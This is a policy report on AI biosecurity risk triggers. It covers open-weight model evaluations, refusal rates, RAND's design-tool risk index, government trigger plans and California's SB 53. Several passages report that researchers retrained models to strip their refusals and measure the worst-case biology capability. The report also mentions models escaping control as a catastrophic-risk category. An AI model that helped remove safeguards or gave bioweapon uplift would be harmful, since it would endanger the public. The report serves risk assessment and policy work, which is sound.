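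### When a model counts as unrestricted

A model is fully unrestricted if anyone can download its weights, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody monitors what they do with it. Publishing the weights usually leads to the other two conditions. A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's researchers retrained the company's open model to stop refusing, it kept its abilities and refused almost nothing. Safeguards would have to be *tamper-resistant*, meaning hard to remove, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem.

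Many users would not need to remove any safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to 542 prompts, some harmless and some dangerous, written by biologists. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Monitoring is also difficult. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. If Congress cannot easily find out which businesses use a model, it has little chance of finding one person running it on a private computer.

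Some cases are less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, labels some open-weight models "unrestricted" and others "restricted use". A trigger should treat both as unrestricted, because licence terms can stop a company from selling a product but will not deter someone planning mass murder. A closed model with few refusals and no monitoring would be about as useful to an attacker as an open one, but its developer could still repair it or shut it down. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could use them as freely as published ones, and a trigger that mentions only releases would miss the theft because it would come without an announcement.

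### When a model counts as biology-capable

Evaluators disagree more about whether a model is capable enough to matter than about whether it is open. The easiest tests check whether a model knows hazardous facts. Harder ones check whether it can troubleshoot an experiment or complete a task on a computer, and the most demanding measure whether it helps people succeed in a laboratory. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

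A trigger also has to specify a score, and a score can overstate or understate a model's ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model may do well because the test questions resemble its training data. A model may also do badly because it refuses to answer. On one biology test with long written answers, OpenAI's open model scored zero as released, while Wallace and colleagues found that a retrained version outscored human experts. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have concluded that the model had no relevant ability. The relevant score for open weights is the highest one that a determined user could get by modifying the model.

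### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it

The retrained model was a version of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

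Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further on biology. The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower than o3 on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, and its safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss was also below it.

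To answer the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained version generally scored highest, but mostly by small margins. On most tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and their results contributed to the decision to go ahead.

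Retraining gpt-oss to see what an attacker could get from it was a much more serious test than checking how often a model refuses, which had been the usual practice. But the researchers acknowledged that they did not retrain the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those. If anything, this exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, but it also means the study did not establish how capable existing open models already were in an attacker's hands.

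Forecasters had associated o3's VCT score with a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic, which makes o3 a less reassuring yardstick. OpenAI could correctly describe o3 as below High even though the forecasters' condition had been met, because the two thresholds measure different things.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models reliably follow closed ones, a closed model's results indicate what will soon be available without restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

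How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for offensive cyber tasks in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three simulated networks, a model whose weights Moonshot AI published in November matched a closed model from June.

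None of these estimates is about biology. The US and UK governments also tested an earlier Moonshot model together, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Government testers may know more about models' biological abilities than they publish, since detailed results could help an attacker. The public has to infer those abilities from other skills.

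In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. It exceeded all the human experts' scores on SecureBio's tests of expert-level biology knowledge. By a rough estimate, an open model should have reached that level around August 2026 if open models trail closed ones by four months in biology, or around November if they trail by seven. The lag in biology could be longer than in other fields, but anyone planning for such a release should probably assume that it has happened or will happen soon.

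Because the release is predictable, it provides little new information. An analyst who expected an open version within months should have raised the forecast for the following year when the closed model passed the test. The release is then mainly a reason to act, but a government that wants safeguards ready in time should start preparing when a closed model reaches the level, because it may have only a few months before the open release.

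### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning levels

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so it matters how Chinese institutions assess them. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a risk framework. It sets red lines, along with *yellow lines* that serve as early warnings. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The wording does not specify how much lower, so a microbiology textbook might cross the line if it is read literally.

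*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applies the framework to 18 models, 13 of them open. Under the framework, a model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk has fallen.

Every model outscored human experts on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, though only two experts took it. They averaged 60.5%, while DeepSeek-R1, an open model, scored 86.3%, and an open Qwen model small enough to run on a good laptop scored 73.5%. In laboratory troubleshooting, DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched experts on one test (76.9% against 79.0%) but fell far short on another (20.9% against 38.4%). On a set of subtler dangerous requests in biology, the open models' refusal rates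 ranged from about 13% to 74%, while the best closed model refused 96%.

The laboratory suggested provisional yellow lines based on these tests. A model would cross the line for troubleshooting if its error rate was below the experts' average of 41.3%. In the published results, o4-mini, a closed model, came closest with an error rate of 45%, and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 51%. The laboratory had made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, and thought that more effort might have put some over the line.

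The laboratory scored each model on biological knowledge by averaging its error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. Most of the models scored below 55%, which crosses the laboratory's risk threshold. The laboratory concluded that it was "unable to rule out" that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling.

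This second formula is poorly suited to open models because it raises their scores for refusals that a user can remove. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 64%, well above the threshold, largely because it refused so often. If someone removed the refusals without changing the model's knowledge, the same formula would give about 20%. Evaluators of open-weight models should leave refusals out of the score.

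The prescribed response, controlled deployment, has a similar problem. It is reasonable for a closed model in the yellow zone, but it came too late for the 13 open models, which people had already downloaded. With open weights, a yellow line can therefore affect only the next release.

The laboratory used automated tests instead of trials with people, and it acknowledged that earlier trials had found no significant uplift from models that scored well on such tests. The biological ratings are also old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the report in February 2026, but the update covers only cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

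### Whether the trigger has already been met

An unrestricted biology-capable model has been released or has not, depending on which level of ability the trigger names.

| Meaning of "biology-capable" | Has an open-weight model met it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outscores experts on a written test of hazardous biology | Yes, by July 2025 | All 13 open models tested by Shanghai AI Lab |
| Does about as well in biology as o3, which matched top virologists on the VCT | Probably, in August 2025 | Retrained gpt-oss, on the average of four SecureBio tests |
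| Is as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High | Probably, in April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, on Epoch AI's general index |
| Substantially raises novices' success in a controlled laboratory trial | Not shown | The Active Site trial tested closed models and found no significant effect |

The inference in the third row is the weakest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margins of error, but the index does not measure biology separately. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High only as a precaution. Still, about eight months after GPT-5's launch, anyone could download a model of similar general ability.

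The first definition is too weak to be useful, since a laptop-sized model met it without visible consequences. The last is the most informative, but a trial takes so long that the model would have been public for a year or more before the result arrived. A practical trigger could use a level like the second or third, measured on a biology test chosen in advance, and require evaluators to remove the model's refusals before testing. Evaluators should also be cautious about a clean result. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

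### The Global Risk Index for biological design tools

Many biological design tools are almost certainly unrestricted, because developers typically release them as open weights. It is harder to tell which of them are dangerous.

For their Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, rated 57 leading AI biological tools for dangerous capabilities and for how easily someone could misuse their useful functions. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 were Red, the category of highest concern, and 15 were Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. Several of the Red tools can predict changes that might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. The index classed eight of the 13 as fully open.

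A trigger defined as "the open release of a Red tool" had therefore been met several times before the category existed. A government could still use the index to set other triggers, such as an increase in the number of Red tools or the first open tool with a function that had previously been restricted.

A Red rating is a judgment about potential misuse, and a tool rated Red may still perform the worrying function badly. The US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's spring 2026 survey of recent progress, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, found that biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Several tools received a Red rating for their ability to predict those effects.

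The index is also a snapshot of a field that changes every month. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Automated searches would find new tools, a language model would help screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that looked most serious. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get detailed assessments and early warnings. Tool developers would get a calculator for rating their own models before release, although RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate. The observatory could shorten the delay between a model's release and its assessment. Only the calculator could influence developers before release, and its use would be voluntary.

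Some developers restrict access to their tools or leave dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the genomes used to train it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such filtering slows or deters misusers of an open model but does not block them, since further training can restore what the developer left out. General-purpose AI agents make that training easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents may become able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from public papers and software. A watch list that scores chatbots and design tools separately could miss the danger of combining them.

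### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported growing viruses whose genomes an AI model had designed. The viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. AI-designed viruses were in the news again in August 2026, and commentators began to argue about what they meant for biosecurity.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, described the viruses as an early sign of danger. She argued that there was still time to build several layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons became "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". She wanted the creation of the viruses to trigger action because waiting for a successful weapon would be too late.

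Kaelber takes a position between people who expect AI to invent a civilisation-ending virus and biologists who think it will add nothing to what the best humans can do. He points to a small company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus to carry treatments into the brain. State programmes, companies and some university laboratories could afford work on that scale, and he expects the necessary team to keep shrinking. But he believes AI cannot yet invent a virus from scratch, so the best defence is being able to fight pandemics of known viruses. He also doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would prevent biological attacks as well as they would prevent cyberattacks, because specialised tools do the important design work.

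Guerra and Kaelber disagree less than it may seem. A virus can have a new genome and still follow the general plan of a known one, so AI may be able to produce novel viruses without designing them from scratch.

The demonstrations are good evidence that AI can design a working virus, which some analysts had doubted. They make it more plausible that a well-resourced team could use AI to develop a new weapon. Like Anthropic's five cases, they provide almost no evidence about what novices could do. They also do not show that anyone could use AI to make a virus more harmful to people, which is a different and probably harder problem than making one that works in bacteria.

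### Added risk and accumulated risk

Developers who release open models usually argue that only the added risk counts. If an attacker could already download a model of nearly the same ability, withholding a new one would prevent little harm and deny everyone else the benefits of open weights, which according to UK AISI include private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model once it is released.

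The argument is sound for a single decision, provided the developer compares the model with the right alternatives. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one still adds risk, because the closed model's developer can block dangerous requests, keep records and ban users. SecureBio likewise argues in its account of BioTIER that even the strongest safeguards on closed models give little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free.

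The main objection to comparing each model only with the previous one is that small increases accumulate. Suppose that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, and that developers agree not to release any model that adds more than 50%. Every release would comply with the rule, but after five releases the chance would be about 61% higher than at the start, and after eight it would have more than doubled.

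A protein-design tool that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025 combined functions that used to require separate models, and ran about ten times faster than its predecessor. The experts consulted for NTI's survey described the period as one of continued refinement without fundamental shifts. They may well have been right about each advance, but a series of refinements can still put a task within reach of people who could not do it two years earlier, and this may be happening with design tools.

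A fixed baseline solves part of the problem. In the example, a developer who compared each model with the tools available at the start would find that the fifth release crossed the 50% limit. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, since its High level refers to the tools of 2021, so the objection does not refute its reasoning there. The objection applies to any developer who asks only whether a rival has already released something similar.

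A developer who withholds the fifth release can fairly say that this prevents only the last 10%, since an attacker can still use the fourth. The decision to publish one more model depends largely on what that model adds, but how worried to be and how much to spend on defences depend on everything people can already download. A trigger for revising a risk assessment should therefore track the combined capability of everything available. Evaluators could regularly test the best freely available combination of models and tools against the same baseline year. The trigger would be met when that combination crossed the threshold, even if no single release had done so.

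## Trigger-and-response plans proposed for governments

Each developer is responsible only for its own models, so governments would have to track the combined capability of everything people can download. Three American proposals since 2025 set out what a government should watch for and how it should respond. They resemble the if-then commitments Karnofsky proposed for companies, which control the models their promises cover. But a government has to notice events in laboratories and businesses it doesn't run, and may need a new law before it can respond.

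### The National Academies' plan to watch data

The earliest of the three plans is in the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Academies advise the federal government on science, and President Biden ordered the study in his 2023 executive order on AI. The committee found that biological design tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably cause only local harm. It found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and knew of no dataset that could train one.

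The plan relies on this need for data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was trained on about 200,000 experimentally determined structures in a public database. A model that predicts how easily a virus spreads would similarly need many viral sequences matched with outbreak records. Someone would have to assemble those records before training the model, so the committee argued that good data "can be the leading indicator" of a new capability.

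The committee recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, continuously monitor data and AI capabilities. The first two columns of the table summarise the committee's four examples, and the third adds who would probably notice each condition first.

| If this appears | Then the agencies should | Likely first to notice |
|---|---|---|
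| Clear associations between viral sequences and the severity of disease | Test whether AI models can predict or design severity | Research funders and journals |
| Good sets of viral sequences linked to epidemiological data | Look for new AI models of transmissibility | Public health agencies and funders |
| AI models that infer from sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more dangerous | Model developers and evaluators |
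| AI models that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk of weapons development | Model developers and laboratories |

If a public health agency published a dataset of the kind in the second row, the institute could test new models for the ability to predict transmissibility. It would need no new powers if the models were public or their developers cooperated. If a model had that ability, the third row would apply. Intelligence agencies, the FBI and DNA suppliers would then have to watch for attempts to modify pathogens, because an AI testing body has neither the sources nor the authority to do so.

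Such handovers are a known weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 discussion among more than 50 experts, who complained that responsibility is split between agencies, jurisdictions and private companies. The Academies' plan would need someone responsible for passing each finding to the next agency.

### How early a warning data can give

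A dataset is a better guide to the field in which a capability may appear than to when it will appear. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 and the first version of AlphaFold appeared in 2018, so an agency that had treated the database as a sign of imminent danger would have been on alert for decades.

Data also tends to accumulate gradually. The National Academies describe most life-science data as fragmented and suggest that researchers could combine many small datasets. It may therefore be unclear when a "robust" dataset has become available, unless an agency has already decided how many sequences and what quality of records would count. The committee called for a set of thresholds but left the agencies to choose them. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, discusses quantifiable thresholds for additional review and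 reporting.

An agency could also miss the warning, because drug and biotechnology companies generate a lot of biological data and need not announce what they have. Developers may also need less specialised data than the plan assumes. The National Academies note in another chapter that the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous amounts of general data, which developers then adapt to a particular field. A small private dataset might be enough for that adaptation.

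The plan's best feature is that the government pays for much of the public data. The same report urges federal agencies to fund large, AI-ready biological datasets and make them public, so officials would often know about a sensitive dataset years before its release. They could require a security review as a condition of the grant without needing a new law. This would work much better than waiting for the dataset to appear and then looking for dangerous models.

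### Whether anyone acted on the recommendation

Neither the Defense Department nor the institute appears to have adopted the strategy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2026, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues) reported that no mechanism existed for tying safeguards to specific advances. The agencies may be monitoring data in secret, but the plan would need the cooperation of developers and scientists, who cannot follow it if they don't know about it.

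The fourth condition may already have been met. In September 2025, researchers announced AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Slides published by the Asia Centre for Health Security (2026) describe this work as demonstrating AI's "capacity to author viable viral agents". But the Academies' condition does not specify how often the designs must work for a model to generate viruses "predictably", or whether a virus harmless to people counts.

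*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity*, a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher published in December 2025, praised the plan for its "concrete, measurable indicators". It repeated the judgment that creating new self-replicating pathogens was far beyond current tools, but did not mention the viruses announced three months earlier, possibly because viruses that infect bacteria seemed irrelevant. Even so, readers had no source they could check to see whether the condition had been met.

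The announcement was reason enough to start the prescribed risk assessment. The agencies could carry it out under their existing powers, and a false alarm would waste only some staff time, so ambiguity matters less here than it would for a drastic measure.

### Panjabi's bird-flu trigger

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) recalls learning in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

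Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission would turn such a report into an emergency. The team worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, and found no unexpected rise in cases. Panjabi told the adviser that the President did not need to be alerted, and that he would report back if the facts changed.

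He credits the trigger with preventing two mistakes: dismissing a real emergency and escalating a false one. The Cambodian case is evidence only for the second, since there was no emergency to dismiss, but it does show that a trigger can be useful even then. Without the trigger, officials might have argued about how alarming two infections were, and the prospect of a pandemic could easily have led them to escalate.

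The circumstances were unusually favourable. Health officials knew how to look for transmission between people, Panjabi's team was responsible for interpreting the results, and briefing the President required no new law. Even so, the check could have missed early spread. If the number of people ill had doubled every four days, starting from two, there would have been 64 after 20 days, and ordinary variation in emergency-room visits might have hidden them. A normal patient count soon after the first cases is therefore weak evidence that a virus isn't spreading, so it was sensible to keep checking.

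Panjabi's trigger also depended on officials who remembered it and had the adviser's trust. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity leadership over nearly 30 years and six administrations. An informal agreement is unlikely to last through several of those cycles, so a plan for AI would need to be in writing, with an office responsible for it.

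### A crossed threshold with no response

Panjabi argues that the US has not applied the same discipline to AI and biology. He cites a September 2026 warning from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Gates was most concerned about whether AI could design a weapon capable of killing millions. Panjabi agrees that AI had crossed a line, but writes that "nothing followed" because nobody had decided beforehand what response that should trigger.

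This criticism is fair to make of the government, but not of every company. Anthropic and OpenAI had already strengthened their safeguards when they could no longer rule out that their models had reached thresholds the companies had set. The White House accord that President Trump and AI companies signed in October is voluntary and, in Panjabi's view, still leaves companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on.

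Gates's threshold also lacked a standard for confirming that it had been crossed. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the RAND researcher Steph Guerra as saying in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She and Gates may have meant different thresholds. Neither remark included a test that would show who was right, so a government with a response ready would not have known whether to use it.

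### Panjabi's three triggers for AI

Panjabi thinks the next important threshold is whether AI can help someone physically make what has been designed on a computer. Someone with a written protocol still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and he believes AI has not yet removed those barriers. His three triggers would be signs that these barriers are weakening. The table gives his proposals in the first two columns and an assessment of whether they would work in the others.

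| Trigger | Measure Panjabi pairs with it | Likely first to notice | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models for misuse before release | AI companies and researchers running trials | The federal government cannot make companies submit to testing |
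| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories | Suppliers cannot easily tell how a customer designed a sequence |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers | Researchers running laboratory trials | A general screening requirement needs legislation |

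In the bird-flu case, officials first looked for transmission and would then have briefed the President. The first two AI measures are mainly ways to detect triggers. Evaluators test whether models can help non-experts, and tracing tools help a supplier recognise an AI-generated sequence. A government that waited for these triggers before introducing the measures might never learn that the triggers had been met. It should therefore introduce both measures now and add a separate response. For example, a supplier that receives a suspicious DNA order could hold the shipment, keep its records and inform the FBI.

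#### Non-experts solving experimental problems

The first trigger has probably been met if "someone" can mean a single novice, because UK AISI's internal studies found that novices using AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. If the evidence must also show that AI made the difference, the novices need to be compared with a control group, and the Active Site trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

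Testing before release would not fully settle this, because evaluators usually have only days or weeks to test a model. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists discussion pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The federation suggests that governments develop the ability to measure uplift quickly and track it over time. Government evaluators could test public models without permission, but they would need the developer's consent or a new legal power to test unreleased ones. At least one leading company might accept such a power, since Anthropic has proposed that developers test for catastrophic risks and be accountable to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

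#### AI-generated sequences reaching a supplier

The second trigger is the most concrete of the three, since an order has a date, a customer and a delivery address. The supplier would have to establish that the ordered sequence is dangerous and that AI generated it.

Most large DNA suppliers already compare orders with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. A federal framework published in April 2024 widened the definition of a sequence of concern to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. The National Academies warn that such sequences are difficult to identify because it is hard to infer what a new design does without knowing its intended use. No standards exist for the background information that should accompany an order.

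Determining whether AI was involved is harder still. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose that design tools record how a user produced each sequence and sign the record with a cryptographic key tied to the computer's hardware. A supplier could then detect whether anyone had altered the record. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in watermarking, which Panjabi, a commission member, supports. The report also calls for software that can distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones, which would help when a design has no watermark or record.

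A missing record alone would not be very suspicious. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, no malicious order has a valid record, and 5% of legitimate orders lack one. An order without a record then has about a one in 50,000 chance of being malicious, 20 times the average. That may justify a closer look at the customer but not a revised national risk assessment. Frequent false alarms from naturally occurring microbes eroded trust in BioWatch, a US programme for detecting biological agents released in cities.

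To prevent an attack, a supplier hardly needs to know whether AI was involved, because it should refuse to send a dangerous sequence to an unverified customer regardless of who or what designed it. AI's role matters to analysts who are revising a risk assessment, but they would have to allow for legitimate uses, since an AI-generated sequence from a dangerous virus may well be part of a vaccine project. For example, the National Academies describe vaccine researchers who waited several weeks for permission to use AlphaFold 3 in work on mpox, because its developers had planned to block designs involving certain viruses.

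#### Less need for hands-on experience

Only a trial with a control group could convincingly prove that the third trigger had occurred. The largest such trial so far ran for eight weeks in mid-2025, and its results appeared in early 2026. The response could take much longer. Panjabi notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January 2026. If Congress waited for proof before passing it, suppliers might start the wider screening long after AI had begun to help novices.

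The US government can encourage screening of nucleic acid orders without Congress. The 2024 framework directed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal purchasing rules more widely and argues that requirements for selling in the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen too. It also identifies congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction as obstacles, although screening has support from both parties and from industry.

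Governments have little reason to delay screening until this trigger occurs. Screening would also help against an attacker who never used AI, and Panjabi seems to want it now, since he complains about the stalled bill. Proof that novices needed less experience would better justify measures that are too burdensome to adopt as a precaution, such as requiring a licence for every benchtop synthesizer.

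### RAND's framework for biological design tools

RAND's December 2026 framework for biological design tools links specific hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and matches them with policy responses, including preparatory steps for policymakers. The RAND researchers argue that existing rules are not equipped to respond to new hazardous capabilities in near real time.

Their statement that no mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances is too broad if it covers all AI, because the leading companies have had policies that do this for their general-purpose models since 2023. The statement is more accurate for design tools. Some developers of these tools restrict access or leave out dangerous data, but they generally decide this for themselves, one tool at a time.

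An invented example illustrates the value of preparatory steps. Suppose a government is worried about tools that predict how mutations change a virus. It sets a threshold at a correlation of 0.60 between a tool's predictions and unpublished laboratory results, and wants any tool above that level to be available only to vetted users. The best tool now scores 0.40, and the best score rises by 0.02 a month.

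| Best score | Months from now | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | Choose the test and keep its data secret |
| 0.48 | 4 | Start writing access rules and organising the vetting of users |
| 0.60 | 10 | Apply the rules |

The second row assumes that the rules and vetting take six months to prepare, so work must begin six months before the threshold, when the best tool scores 0.48. If the government waited for a score of 0.60, the rules would not be ready until month 16. A developer could publish the weights in the meantime, and the government could not restrict them afterwards.

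Progress may also come in jumps. If the next tool went straight from 0.46 to 0.65, the government would have no warning at 0.48. It could start preparing earlier, but it would risk writing rules for a capability that takes years to arrive. The threshold of 0.60 would also be hard to justify. OpenAI has the same problem with its provisional thresholds for Critical capability.

Nobody would automatically know when a tool crossed such a threshold. A university laboratory can publish a design tool without telling the government, so evaluators would have to find the tool and test it. RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory could do much of the searching, but testing would still require the secret test data, and a government would have to decide whether to accept a research organisation's finding as confirmation.

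A government's power to respond to a tool depends on who made it and whether it is already public. A government can require the laboratories it funds to ask for a review before they publish, but it has much less control over privately funded developers and almost none over foreign ones. Once a tool is public, restricting access is pointless, and the government has to respond in other ways, such as by improving the screening of DNA orders or speeding up vaccine development. A trigger-and-response plan therefore needs two responses for each capability, one for tools their developers still control and one for tools anyone can download. Many of the tools that RAND has rated most concerning are already public.

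### The workshop in Paris

RAND had tested support for such plans almost two years earlier. RAND and NTI brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The experts answered questionnaires beforehand, and one of the three sessions covered risk thresholds and mitigations. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports "strong support" for modular if-then frameworks that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses. A government could revise one trigger in such a framework without renegotiating the rest.

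*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants saw such thresholds as a way to act in time even when nobody can fully quantify the risk. They wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios. This is reasonable, since an agency can check whether a tool has passed a test without first estimating how many people it might kill. But someone still has to choose the pass mark, and without any estimate of harm they may set it far too high or too low.

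Participants supported the general approach. In its account of the meeting, NTI wrote that they stressed that technical experts need to agree on red lines for unacceptable biological risks, and that policymakers' support for those red lines needs to be built. People who agree that governments should have triggers can still disagree about every specific one. The meeting was also small, and its subject was likely to attract people who already worried about it, so the result is weak evidence of what legislators or tool developers would accept.

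Participants also suggested that flexible "coalitions of the willing" develop solutions that others could adapt. A few governments could probably agree on a test sooner than all the countries with biotechnology industries could. They could also require reviews from the laboratories they fund. But if a developer outside the coalition published a tool that crossed the threshold, the members would have to rely on measures within their own borders, such as DNA screening and vaccine preparation.

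## Harm thresholds and reporting triggers in law

The plans to monitor AI capabilities would have governments act before anyone is hurt. Under American state laws, the largest AI companies must publish their own thresholds in advance, but they usually have to report an event only after it has caused death or injury. Regulators in the European Union can step in earlier.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

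California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers models that commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without human oversight, models that escape control, and models that give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

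The figure of 50 includes serious injuries as well as deaths, though people sometimes shorten it to "50 deaths". An attack that killed two people and seriously injured 60 would exceed the threshold. A single chemical attack on a crowded building might also exceed it, although Anthropic gives chemical weapons lower priority than biological ones.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is a legal version of uplift. A developer can defend a dangerous answer by showing that a textbook contains much the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it, so the standard doesn't loosen as rival chatbots improve. Company policies differ on whether to count what other models already provide.

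SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework describing its safeguards and its thresholds for recognising a catastrophic risk. It does not prohibit the release of a model that poses such a risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This partly provides the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted. Each violation of the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company of that size. A company with vague thresholds also runs less risk of a penalty than one with precise thresholds.

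SB 53's main duties do not cover a model below the computing limit, however capable it is in biology. They almost certainly do not cover biological design tools either, because the law applies only to models trained on broad data for general use. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models might need further legislation.

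### Reportable incidents in California and New York

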